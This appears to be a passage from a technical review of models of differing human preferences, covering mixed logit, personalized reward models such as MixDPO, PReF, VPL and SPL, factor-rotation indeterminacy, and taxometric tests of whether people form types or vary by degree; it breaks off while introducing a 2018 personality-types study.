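Economists and market researchers usually observe choices rather than ratings. Their basic tool, the logit model, extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Each option j has a list of attributes x_j, such as price and travel time, and its score is the sum of these attributes, each multiplied by its coefficient in β. If everyone has the same coefficients, the model makes a strange prediction about new options.

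If the sixty people in P and the thirty in Q choose between an answer that suits P perfectly and one that suits Q, P's answer gets 67% of the choices and Q's gets 33%. If a copy of P's answer is then added, a logit model with a single set of coefficients keeps the ratio between the two original answers at two to one and gives the copy the same score as P's original answer, so it predicts shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. In reality, nobody in Q would have a reason to switch, and the people in P would divide between the two identical answers, so each of the three answers would get a third.

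The mixed logit, or random-coefficients, model solves this by giving each person their own coefficients, β_i = β + δ_i. An option's predicted share is its probability of being chosen, averaged over the distribution of coefficients. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can come as close as we like to any model in which people choose the option they value most. This requires that the distribution can be chosen freely. Researchers often pick a normal distribution, which lets some people like an attribute that others dislike, or a lognormal one when the coefficient must have the same sign for everyone, as when nobody prefers to pay more.

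Marketing researchers often fit such a model with a method called hierarchical Bayes. Each respondent might choose a dozen times among invented products with different brands, features and prices, which is too few to estimate all of that person's coefficients from those choices alone. The computer starts with a guess at the population's mean and spread, draws plausible coefficients for each respondent based on that guess and the respondent's own choices, and then redraws the mean and spread based on everyone's coefficients. After thousands of rounds, the draws show the range of tastes in the market and the uncertainty about each respondent. The method also estimates which tastes go together, so a respondent's choices about price can improve the estimate of how much they care about brand.

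### Personal weights in image generation

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use the same structure to predict which of two AI-generated images a person will prefer. They trained a model to score images on 50 visual dimensions, which they had condensed from about 500 attributes such as art style, colours and mood. A user's reward for an image is a weighted sum of the 50 scores, with weights

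λ_u = G + b_u.

All users share G, and b_u is the personal departure, which a penalty pulls towards zero. Li and colleagues use a similar form, representing each chatbot user with a shared profile plus a personal offset.

Bai and colleagues tested their model on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices between images. They held back 50 choices per user and trained on the rest. The full model predicted 77.1% of the held-back choices correctly, against 69.5% for a version that used the same weights for everyone. This is good evidence that the users' tastes differ.

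The evidence for the formula G + b_u in particular is weaker. Bai and colleagues compared it with a version that fits each user separately. The shared part added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy for users with 21 to 30 training choices and 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It added nothing for users with 11 to 20 choices, who should benefit most according to the theory. One likely reason is that the comparison version also pulled each user's weights towards a set of global weights. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of shrinkage and did not test a version without shrinkage.

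In a separate test, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty that pulls people towards the common taste. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with a mild penalty and fell to about 74.7% with the strongest one. The researchers selected only the most active users, and all 631 had made at least 61 choices in total, so the study can't show how well the model works for people who have made only two or three.

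Bai and colleagues also used the personal weights to steer an image generator. The AI model GPT-5.5, given a description of each user's taste, chose the steered images over ordinary ones in 63% of comparisons. The users themselves didn't judge these images.

### MixDPO and the strength of preferences

In MixDPO, Imai and colleagues apply the mixed logit to chatbot training. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that the probability of choosing the better answer depends on β times the gap between the answers' scores, where β measures how sharply people respond to the gap. MixDPO replaces DPO's single fixed β with a distribution and learns its mean and spread from the data.

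Suppose half of all choices have a β of 0.5 and half have a β of 2. When answer A leads by four points, 6% of choices go to B. If every choice had a β of 1.25, the average of the two, only 0.7% would go to B. A model with varying β therefore gives a higher probability to choices of the lower-scoring answer, and those choices have less influence on training.

Imai and colleagues trained two small language models on three datasets. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the one the same model gave before preference training. Lognormal and gamma are two shapes for the distribution of β.

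| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

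The lognormal version was ahead of DPO in all six comparisons, but only its lead on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had both the largest gains and the largest losses. It fell far behind DPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness that Imai and colleagues chose as a case with relatively uniform preferences. The choice of distribution evidently matters a lot, even when both distributions start from the same average β.

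MixDPO has no parameters for individual people, and β is always positive. If the model scores A above B, it therefore predicts that every kind of person is more likely to choose A, though by different amounts. It cannot represent P and Q, who want opposite things. When members of the smaller group choose B, the model can only represent them as responding weakly to quality. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their method as modelling how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality.

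They also report that, on PRISM, MixDPO improved results for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. They measured how much more probable the trained model made the answer that members of a group had preferred. A model that became more decisive overall could raise this measure for every group, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned what distinguishes the groups.

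### HUMAINE and departures for groups

HUMAINE, a project of the research company Prolific, models how demographic groups, rather than individuals, depart from the typical person. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots side by side about a topic they chose, then said which was better overall and on four qualities, or declared a tie.

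The statistical model gives each of 28 chatbots a general skill. It adds adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation, and estimates from the data how large the adjustments for each of the three tend to be. The model shrinks small groups' adjustments towards zero, so their estimates draw on data from everyone else. Petrova and colleagues weight the groups by their share in the census, so a group that was over-represented in the study doesn't dominate the ranking.

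Age made the most difference. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, a 2025 model, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

These averages can exaggerate the differences between groups, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable and a trivial difference in skill could move one of them several places. Shrinkage has the opposite effect and makes groups look more alike than they are. The model also adds the adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. It makes the same prediction for any two people with the same age group, ethnicity and politics,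 although they may disagree with each other more than different groups do on average.

### The case for starting from a typical person

The main advantage of describing people this way is that it works with very little data. Someone who has answered no questions is assigned the population average, which is the single guess with the lowest expected squared error. Once they have answered three questions, their estimate is usually better than one based on those answers alone. The modeler also doesn't have to decide how many types of people there are, and with enough answers, the estimate for someone with unusual views can reach any position.

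The description also separates shared preferences from individual differences. In Bai and colleagues' model, the vector G represents the taste that users have in common, whereas a blend of extreme types has no such component until somebody calculates it. However, an average describes a shared preference only when the departures from it are small. If the variance of caution were 0.1, nearly everyone would be content with an answer near the average of 2.6. With a variance of 3.24, we could infer little from the same average about what people would accept, so anyone who reports μ as a shared preference should also report τ².

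### One centre or several

A bell curve around one centre assumes that people are equally likely to depart from the average in either direction. It also makes large departures very rare, so under this model an extreme set of answers is mainly due to chance in the sampling. This is why, in the running example, a member of R who consistently asks for a caution of 8 gets an estimate of 5.3. These assumptions are reasonable for a quantity like height.

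A model with several centres first assigns each person a probability of belonging to each cluster and then allows for a departure from that cluster's own average:

θ_i = μ_k + δ_i, for a person in cluster k.

Suppose the model has learned that 90% of people have a caution of 2 and 10% have a caution of 8, with no spread around either point. One person's three answers average 8. Noise would rarely produce such answers from someone at 2, so the probability that this person belongs to R is about 97%, even though R is small. The model now estimates their caution at 7.8, whereas the model with one centre gave 5.3 from the same answers. Shrinkage still occurs, but it pulls members of R towards other members of R.

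With no spread around the centres, this is the latent class model, and its estimates are poor for people between the clusters. Someone whose answers average 5 is equally far from both centres, so the answers don't favour either one. The estimate stays at 2.6 even after a thousand such answers, whereas the model with one centre would be very close to 5. Allowing some spread within each cluster fixes this, because the person can then be an unusual member of one of them.

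Analysts must still choose the number of clusters, and a small cluster is hard to find if nobody knows who belongs to it. Once the members are known, locating their centre takes little data. Three answers from each of ten people are enough to place R's average to within about half a point.

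## Describing each person as a point on continuous dimensions

A typical-person model can let people depart from the average on every question separately, but answers to different questions are usually correlated. Someone who wants an assistant to mention risks probably also wants it to recommend seeing a professional, so one number can describe much of both preferences. Continuous-latent models represent each person by a few such numbers, which serve as coordinates. These models don't determine whether people form groups in the resulting space, which taxometric tests are designed to check.

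### Factor analysis, ideal points and matrix factorization

Psychologists use factor analysis for questionnaires and ability tests. In this model, person i's answer to question j is

x_ij = m_j + λ_j · z_i + e_ij.

Here m_j is the average answer to the question, and z_i holds the person's coordinates, which psychologists call factors. The loadings λ_j measure how strongly each factor influences the answer. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The term e_ij is noise plus anything peculiar to that question. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between two questions is the dot product of their loadings. Analysts can therefore estimate the loadings from the correlations between questions, without knowing anybody's coordinates.

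Coombs's ideal-point model places people and answers on the same map. With answer A at q_A and answer B at q_B,

P(i prefers A to B) = h(‖q_B − z_i‖² − ‖q_A − z_i‖²),

where h is a rising function that gives 50% when both answers are equally far away. In PAL, Chen and colleagues also learn the map. A small neural network converts a language model's internal representation of each text into a position, because distances in the original representation may not match people's sense of which answers are alike.

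Matrix factorization, a standard method in recommender systems, fills the table of people and items with

score_ij = v_j · z_i,

where v_j holds the item's coordinates. The ideal-point model looks different but is closely related, as we can see by multiplying out the squared distance:

−‖q_j − z_i‖² = 2 q_j · z_i − ‖q_j‖² − ‖z_i‖².

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. This leaves a matrix factorization plus a fixed score for each answer, −‖q_j‖², which is the same for everyone. In the running example, with A at (4, 2) and B at (6, 2), A's lead over B is 2 minus 0.4 times the person's directness. That is 1.2 for P, −1.2 for Q and 0 for R. Caution has dropped out of the formula, so we can't learn how many warnings somebody wants from this pair, even if the person compares the two answers a hundred times.

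The ideal-point model gives each person a preferred score, so it can represent someone with moderate tastes, such as a person who wants a caution of 5 and dislikes both 2 and 8. A plain matrix factorization with one coordinate for caution can't represent this person, because anyone who likes caution always prefers more of it, and someone with a coordinate of zero doesn't care how cautious a response is.

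### Why the axes have no fixed meaning

Suppose a survey asks how strongly people agree with four requests to an AI assistant, and factor analysis finds the loadings in the "original" columns below. The "turned" columns show the loadings for the same survey after a 45-degree rotation of the axes.

| Request | Factor 1, original | Factor 2, original | Factor 1, turned | Factor 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
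| Get to the point | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Skip the pleasantries | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Mention the risks | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tell me when to see a professional | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

An analyst who used the original loadings would name the factors "directness" and "caution", while one who used the rotated loadings might name them "strong wishes about style" and "warnings rather than brevity". Both sets of loadings imply a covariance of 0.64 between the top two requests, 0.64 between the bottom two, and 0 between requests from different pairs. Because the implied covariances are the same, no amount of data on these correlations could show which analyst is right.

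In general, if we multiply the table of loadings Λ by a rotation H and rotate everyone's coordinates the opposite way, the factors' contribution to the covariances does not change, because ΛH(ΛH)ᵀ = ΛHHᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Münch, van de Wiel and colleagues (2021) give this result in *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression* and add that people's coordinates are undetermined even for fixed loadings. In the example, each person gives four answers, but the model has six unknowns per person: two factors and four noise terms.

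Matrix factorization allows the space to be stretched and skewed as well as turned. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that any invertible matrix R can go between the two tables without changing their product, because ZᵀV = ZᵀR⁻¹RV. Two people may look close together in one version and far apart in another, although every predicted score is the same. To find out whether two groups disagree, an analyst should therefore compare their predicted choices rather than their coordinates.

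Analysts usually choose a rotation that makes the factors easy to name. The most popular method, Varimax, maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. In the table, this variance is higher for the original version, where the squared loadings are 0.64 or 0, than for the rotated version, where they are all 0.32. Varimax keeps the axes at right angles. Promax, as *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) explains, starts from the Varimax solution and allows other angles between the axes, so the factors can be correlated.

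Such a rotation can recover the true factors if they have a suitable distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, prove that principal component analysis followed by Varimax does this as the data grow, up to the factors' order and signs. The proof requires independent factors with heavy tails, so that most people are near zero on a factor and a few are far from it. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives a related result for noiseless data: independent factors are identifiable, up to order and scale, if none of them follows a bell curve. Independent bell curves of equal width form a round cloud that is the same in every direction, so the data can't determine where the axes should go.

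### How far blend weights fix the axes

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one removes much of this freedom, because most rotations would give somebody a negative weight. But any triangle that contains all the people still fits equally well. For example, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 10) contains P, Q and R. Members of P have weights of 70%, 10% and 20% on those corners, members of Q have 10%, 70% and 20%, and members of R have 10%, 10% and 80%. The model makes the same predictions as before, but nobody is a pure type any more. PAL's constraints allow such a triangle.

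Archetypal analysis excludes it by also requiring every type to be a blend of real people. The only triangle that lies within the population and still covers it has its corners at P, Q and R, so the analyst can choose only their order. This works because the example's population has three sharp corners. If the population were a perfectly round cloud, we could rotate the archetypes around its centre by any angle without changing the fit. So blend weights give the axes a stable meaning only if the population's shape determines where the archetypes go.

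### Representing opposite tastes

The sign constraint also affects how many components a model needs. Suppose the only component is directness, measured from the midpoint of 5. With unrestricted weights, members of Q have a weight of 3 and members of P have a weight of −3. In a blend model with one component, everyone's weight must be 1, so P and Q get the same profile. To represent both, the blend model needs another component at P's taste or beyond it.

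Shenfeld and colleagues built a dataset, Attributes, with seven attributes that each have two opposite traits, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude. Each simulated user has traits from two different attributes, which makes 84 kinds of user. Suppose each trait adds a fixed amount to a user's score for answers that have it and subtracts the same amount for answers with the opposite trait. Seven unrestricted components then describe all 84 users, with weights of 1, −1 or 0. A blend model could use 14 types, one for each trait, and describe each user as an equal blend of two. Archetypal analysis would need all 84 users as archetypes for a perfect fit, because no user's profile is a blend of the others'. In practice, an analyst would accept an approximate fit with fewer archetypes.

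Unrestricted weights also allow for tastes that nobody in the training data had. If all the training users liked short answers to some degree, a newcomer who wants long ones can get a negative weight. A blend can't go beyond the model's types, and in archetypal analysis no type can lie beyond the training user who disliked long answers least. The drawback of unrestricted weights is that some negative weights make little sense. A component that measures factual accuracy is useful, but few people want inaccurate answers, and a few noisy responses from a user could give them a negative weight on it.

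### PReF and personal weights on shared components

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses unrestricted weights. A neural network gives each answer several scores, called base rewards, and a user's own reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_i(answer) = z_i · φ(answer),

where φ holds the base rewards and z_i the user's weights. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rewards into choice probabilities. The base rewards are not fixed in advance. The method learns them together with the training users' weights, which is a matrix factorization of a table of choices.

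Training is unstable because the model multiplies the users' weights by the base rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into two smaller ones, and then adjust both parts to make the recorded choices more probable. They also penalize the squared size of the users' weights, which keeps the weights from growing very large. The penalty doesn't stop the axes from rotating, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

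For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and PReF estimates only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. It picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In a simulation, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. The penalty is essential here too, because after a single answer, larger weights can always make the recorded choice more probable, so the estimates would grow indefinitely without it.

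The penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, where PReF predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer either answer in a pair. Typical-person models instead start a new user at the average taste. When PReF is used to generate answers, though, a reward of zero everywhere gives no reason to change the language model's ordinary answer, and developers have already trained that model on many people's preferences. PReF therefore still includes the typical person, but in the language model rather than in the personal reward.

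Shenfeld and colleagues report that ten answers are enough to infer a user's reward. They tested PReF on PRISM, with language models simulating the participants and judging the results. PReF's responses beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after a user had given five answers and 80% after ten. Responses based on instructions the participants had written for a chatbot won 62% of the time. PReF needs many users' judgments of the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't contain, so Shenfeld and colleagues had simulated users supply about 110,000 choices.

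In a test with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices, rather than the ten mentioned above. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a revision selected to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

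This result is encouraging because the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so the test shows little about how well PReF would serve a broad population. The test also didn't compare revisions selected for each volunteer with revisions selected for somebody else, so some of the advantage may come from traits that most volunteers liked, such as a more engaging tone, rather than from matching each person.

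To interpret the base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the rewards' principal components, which are one possible choice of axes, and asked GPT-4 to label the extremes. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the attributes used to generate the data. The instructions asked GPT-4 for phrases of the form "X vs. Y", so the two-sided form of the labels is not a finding.

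### How VPL infers a person's position

In PReF, estimating a new user's weights means solving a small optimization problem. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) trains a neural network to estimate the user's position directly from their answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a system with two main parts, an encoder and a reward decoder:

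1. The encoder takes several pairs of answers that the user has compared, with the user's choices. It outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the user's position, so it gives a region of plausible positions rather than a single point.
2. The system draws a position z at random from that region. In the experiments with language models, this latent vector had 512 or 1,024 coordinates.
3. The decoder takes z and a new answer and outputs a reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the rewards of two answers into a probability.

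Training adjusts both networks to minimize

−log P(the recorded choice, given z) + β × penalty,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 on every coordinate. For a mean of m and a variance of s², it equals

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

added up over the coordinates. It is zero if the encoder outputs the standard normal itself, and 2 for a single coordinate with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. A very small variance is also costly, which discourages the encoder from being certain about a person on little evidence.

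The decoder is a neural network, so unlike PReF, it doesn't have to compute a weighted sum of coordinates. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a related method, VRF, which keeps the weighted sum but infers a distribution for each user.

Poddar and colleagues also found that, because VPL learns from pairwise choices, different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales. If one person's rewards range from −1 to 1 and another's from −100 to 100, the second person's will dominate the sum. They therefore replace each raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

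### The penalty brings back the typical person

The standard normal distribution is centred on zero, so the penalty pulls everyone towards the same point. In a simple case, this is exactly the shrinkage of the previous section. Suppose there is one coordinate, the decoder is linear, and a person gives n answers with an average of y and a noise variance of 3. If we add up the prediction term of the loss over the n answers but count the penalty only once for the person, minimizing the total gives a mean of

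m = y × n / (n + 3β).

With β = 1, the multiplier is n/(n + 3), as in the earlier caution scale example. The linear model θ_i = μ + Λz_i, with z_i drawn from a standard normal, is therefore a typical-person model with departure δ_i = Λz_i. The only difference is that people can depart from the average in just a few directions.

VPL's decoder isn't linear, so normally distributed positions can produce tastes that aren't normally distributed. With a single coordinate, the decoder could assign P's tastes to everyone below 0.25, Q's to those between 0.25 and 1.28, and R's to the rest. These ranges contain 60%, 30% and 10% of a standard normal, so the model could represent all three groups. A person for whom the encoder has no data would be placed at zero, which is in P's range, and would get the majority's taste instead of the average at (4.1, 2.6).

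Poddar and colleagues' results are consistent with VPL falling back on a shared reward. When they flipped half of a simulated user's answers, which makes the answers useless as evidence about the user, VPL was about as accurate as a pooled model. With fewer flips, it was more accurate.

The strength of the pull towards the typical person depends on β. In VPL's experiments on language models, β was 0.0001 for one dataset and zero for the other. At 0.0001, the formula above gives a multiplier of more than 0.999 even after one answer, so there was almost no pull. In the simulated robot tasks, β rose repeatedly from 0 to 1, and the model learned the centre and width of the bell curve from the data.

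*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) replaces VPL's standard normal prior with a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which researchers commonly use to approximate a choice among discrete categories. This moves VPL back towards a model of types.

### When the latent vector stops mattering

The decoder can reduce its errors a good deal by learning what most people like, which doesn't require z. If it learns to ignore z early in training, the encoder gets little useful feedback and can minimize the penalty by giving everyone the same standard normal distribution. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Users still provide their preferences, but their answers no longer affect the rewards, so the system is in effect a pooled model.

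Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in VPL and devised a test for it. For each user, they created an imaginary opposite by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. An encoder that has learned about preferences should give the user and the opposite different positions.

They ran the test on Pets, a simple dataset by Poddar and colleagues with two kinds of simulated user, who disagree only about whether dogs are better than cats. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the encoder's means for a user and the opposite user became m and −m, while the variances stayed the same. The model with 8 billion parameters collapsed, and its encoder gave the same output for both users, although the task was easier than anything a real chatbot would face.

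VPL can place two people at mirror-image points because its coordinates can be negative. In a blend model, a person with weights w has no counterpart with weights −w, so an opposite person would need a different combination of types.

### Swap-guided learning and its gains

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), has three parts:

- An extra training term rewards mirror images. It is smallest when the means for a user and the imaginary opposite point in opposite directions and the logarithms of their variances point in the same direction.
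- A further network reshapes the encoder's bell curve into a more complicated distribution. It uses what differs between the user and the opposite to shift positions, and what they share to stretch them.
- The decoder uses z to rescale and shift its representation of each answer. This lets a clear signal about the user have a large effect and an unclear one a small effect.

Kim and Kim compared the methods on UltraFeedback-P, also by Poddar and colleagues. Each simulated user judges answers by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores from GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly and the share of coordinates that were active, meaning they varied noticeably between users.

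| User types | Llama model | Pooled | VPL | SPL | Active, VPL | Active, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 88 | 93 |
| 2 | 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 91 | 97 |
| 4 | 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 | 0 | 82 |
| 4 | 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 | 0 | 96 |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed completely and SPL gained about five percentage points. With two types, SPL gained only about one point. VPL's coordinates were active, but it barely beat the pooled model. So active coordinates show that the encoder distinguishes between users, but not that the distinctions help predict their choices.

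Weakening the penalty didn't reliably prevent collapse. With two types and the smaller Llama model, 88% of VPL's coordinates were active at a β of 0.000003, but none were active at a tenth of that value. Collapse isn't inevitable, though, since Poddar and colleagues reported clear gains for VPL on their versions of this data, using older language models and no penalty.

In tests with four types and the larger Llama model, results for the separate parts suggest that the reshaping network matters most. It reached 59.1% accuracy on its own, and adding either of the other parts raised this to about 62%. Without it, accuracy stayed near 57% in every combination tested. The flexible decoder helped when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the choices. With the smaller Llama model, SPL still reached 61.4%, compared with 58.1% without that decoder.

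SPL's advantage also shrinks when each user has provided few comparisons. With two to four per user, it predicted 58.1% of choices correctly, compared with 56.9% for the pooled model.

The imaginary opposites may cause a problem in everyday use. Someone who reverses every choice would prefer cats to dogs, but also wrong answers to right ones and rude answers to polite ones. If the decoder mirrored preferences exactly, a person at zero would be indifferent between all answers, even right and wrong ones. SPL imposes the mirroring only on the encoder, so the decoder can still learn preferences that everyone shares. UltraFeedback-P is a poor test of whether the decoder learns them, because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types of user agree.

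## Whether data can tell types from dimensions

Factor analysis places people on dimensions even if the population consists of separate types, and latent class analysis sorts people into types even if they vary smoothly, so neither result is evidence that the population has that structure. There is still a factual difference between the two cases, because hardly anyone has tastes between P, Q and R if these are real types, while many people do if tastes vary smoothly. In the smooth case, dividing people into types is only a convenient summary.

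When each person is modeled as a blend of extreme types, the blend weights vary continuously. Evidence that people differ by degree therefore counts against models that assign each person to one hidden class, but not against models of extreme types.

### Two types and one dimension with the same correlations

Suppose a survey has ten questions about how cautious an AI assistant should be. As in the running example, 90% of people have a true position of 2 and 10% have a true position of 8. Each answer adds noise with a variance of 4. Within either type, answers to different questions are unrelated, so the covariance between two questions comes entirely from the gap between the types. If one type has a share of π, and the types' averages differ by d_j on question j and d_k on question k, the covariance is

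π(1 − π) d_j d_k = 0.1 × 0.9 × 6 × 6 = 3.24.

Now suppose there are no types and everyone has a position on one continuous factor with a variance of 1. The covariance is then the product of the two loadings, λ_j λ_k, and loadings of 1.8 also give 3.24. In general, setting λ_j = d_j √(π(1 − π)) reproduces the covariance for every pair of questions. An analyst with only the correlations can't tell the two populations apart.

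The averages of three types lie on a plane, so two factors can reproduce their correlations. In general, K factors can do the same for K + 1 types. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, trace this result to work by David Bartholomew and by Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye, and warn that a factor analysis of a population with six classes will probably find five factors that fit well. A latent class analysis can lead to the opposite mistake, because it may need several classes to imitate one continuous factor.

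### What the correlations leave out

The full set of answers contains more information than the correlations. In the example, averaging each person's ten answers reduces the noise variance to 0.4. About one person in a thousand then has an average between 4 and 6 if there are two types, compared with 19% if caution follows a bell curve with the same mean and variance. Statisticians can measure such differences with skewness, which describes how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which describes how heavy its tails are. A bell curve has zero skewness, and its kurtosis is also zero on the usual scale, which subtracts the bell curve's value.

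Lubke and Neale tested whether software can use this information. They simulated populations with types only, dimensions only, or both, and generated 100 datasets of answers to ten questions from each. They could usually identify the right kind of population by comparing how well different models fitted the full answers. Success depended on how far apart the types were and how many people each contained.

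The simulated data met all the models' assumptions, which real surveys rarely do. If answers within a single population are skewed, for example because most people are near one end of the scale, the software may add classes just to reproduce the skew. But fitting the wrong model can also produce detectable errors, because models that can imply the same correlations don't necessarily produce the same estimates when fitted to the same answers. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) shows that a two-class model fitted to the full answers from a population with one bell-curved factor gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances.

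Even two clear humps don't prove that there are two types, because a continuous dimension can also have few people in the middle. In that case the distinction matters little in practice, since a developer designing an assistant mainly needs to know that hardly anyone wants a caution of 5.

### Meehl's test for hidden types

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometrics to test whether a difference between people is one of kind or degree. They first applied it to vulnerability to schizophrenia, which Meehl suspected was a distinct category. One of their procedures, MAXCOV (short for "maximum covariance"), works like this:

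1. Choose three questions that should distinguish members of the supposed type from everyone else.
2. Sort people by their answer to the first question and divide them into slices.
3. Within each slice, calculate the covariance between the other two questions.
4. Plot the covariances in order. A peak suggests a hidden type, and a flat line suggests a dimension.
5. Repeat with each of the other questions as the one used for sorting.

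The peak appears because the covariance within a slice is π(1 − π) d_j d_k, where π is now the type's share of that slice. A slice that consists almost entirely of one type has a covariance near zero, and an evenly mixed slice has the highest. With a bell-curved factor, people in every slice vary equally around the position their first answer suggests, so the covariance is the same everywhere. For the caution survey, the expected values are:

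| Answer to first question | Share of slice in R | Covariance with two types | Covariance with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.85 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 10% | 3.24 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 33% | 7.99 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 69% | 7.69 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 91% | 2.98 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.18 | 1.79 |

Plots of real data are less clear. The slices that would show the peak for a small group contain few people, so their covariances are noisy. Skewed answers can also produce a slope or a hump even when there are no types. For years, researchers judged these plots by eye.

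In 2007 John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a more systematic approach. It simulates two data sets that resemble the real answers, one with types and one with a dimension, and runs the same procedure on both. The comparison curve fit index then measures which simulated curve is closer to the real one. A value of 0.5 means both fit equally well. Researchers read values above 0.55 as evidence for types, below 0.45 as evidence for a dimension, and anything in between as ambiguous.

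### A count of 317 findings

Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, combined the taxometric studies that used this index, collecting 317 findings from 183 articles on subjects ranging from depression to attachment styles. A dimension was supported by 240 findings and types by 53, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1, while 24 were ambiguous. The estimated average of the index was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

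Of 185 findings from studies that used the older method, without the index, 58% favoured types, compared with 17% of findings from studies that used the index. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the types in the early literature were spurious. Simulations don't support the alternative explanation, that the new method is biased against types. In one set of tests, averaging the index over several procedures identified the true structure 99.4% of the time.

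A more serious concern is that a study with few members of a rare type might miss that type. Haslam and colleagues doubt that this explains the overall result. Larger samples produced no more evidence of types than smaller ones, and studies of patients produced no more than studies of the general public, although mental disorders are much more common among patients. Their argument concerns the literature as a whole, so it can't rule out a small group in any particular survey.

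How researchers recruit people can also create artificial types. If half of a survey's respondents come from a privacy campaign and half from a technology company's customers, they may form two groups that don't exist in the general population. Haslam and colleagues tested whether combining samples affected the index and found no significant effect, but anyone who merges several sets of AI ratings should still check for this problem.

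A few characteristics, including problem gambling, autism and biological sex, looked like types in independent studies, but the evidence did not clearly favour types in any broad domain. Personality was consistently dimensional, and so was a mixed category that included racist attitudes, interest in science and religious fundamentalism. This mixed category is the closest to the preferences discussed here. A developer with no other evidence should therefore expect people to differ by degree, although none of the domains covered what people want from an AI system.

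Haslam and colleagues found that habits of answering, such as trying to make a good impression, were also dimensional. So the two types in the European Social Survey that seemed to agree or disagree with everything probably don't represent separate kinds of respondent.

### Four personality types in 1.5 million questionnaires

Martin Gerlach, Beatrice Farb, William Revelle and Luís Amaral reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types across four large data sets* (2018). They used more than 1.5 million online questionnaires that measured neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

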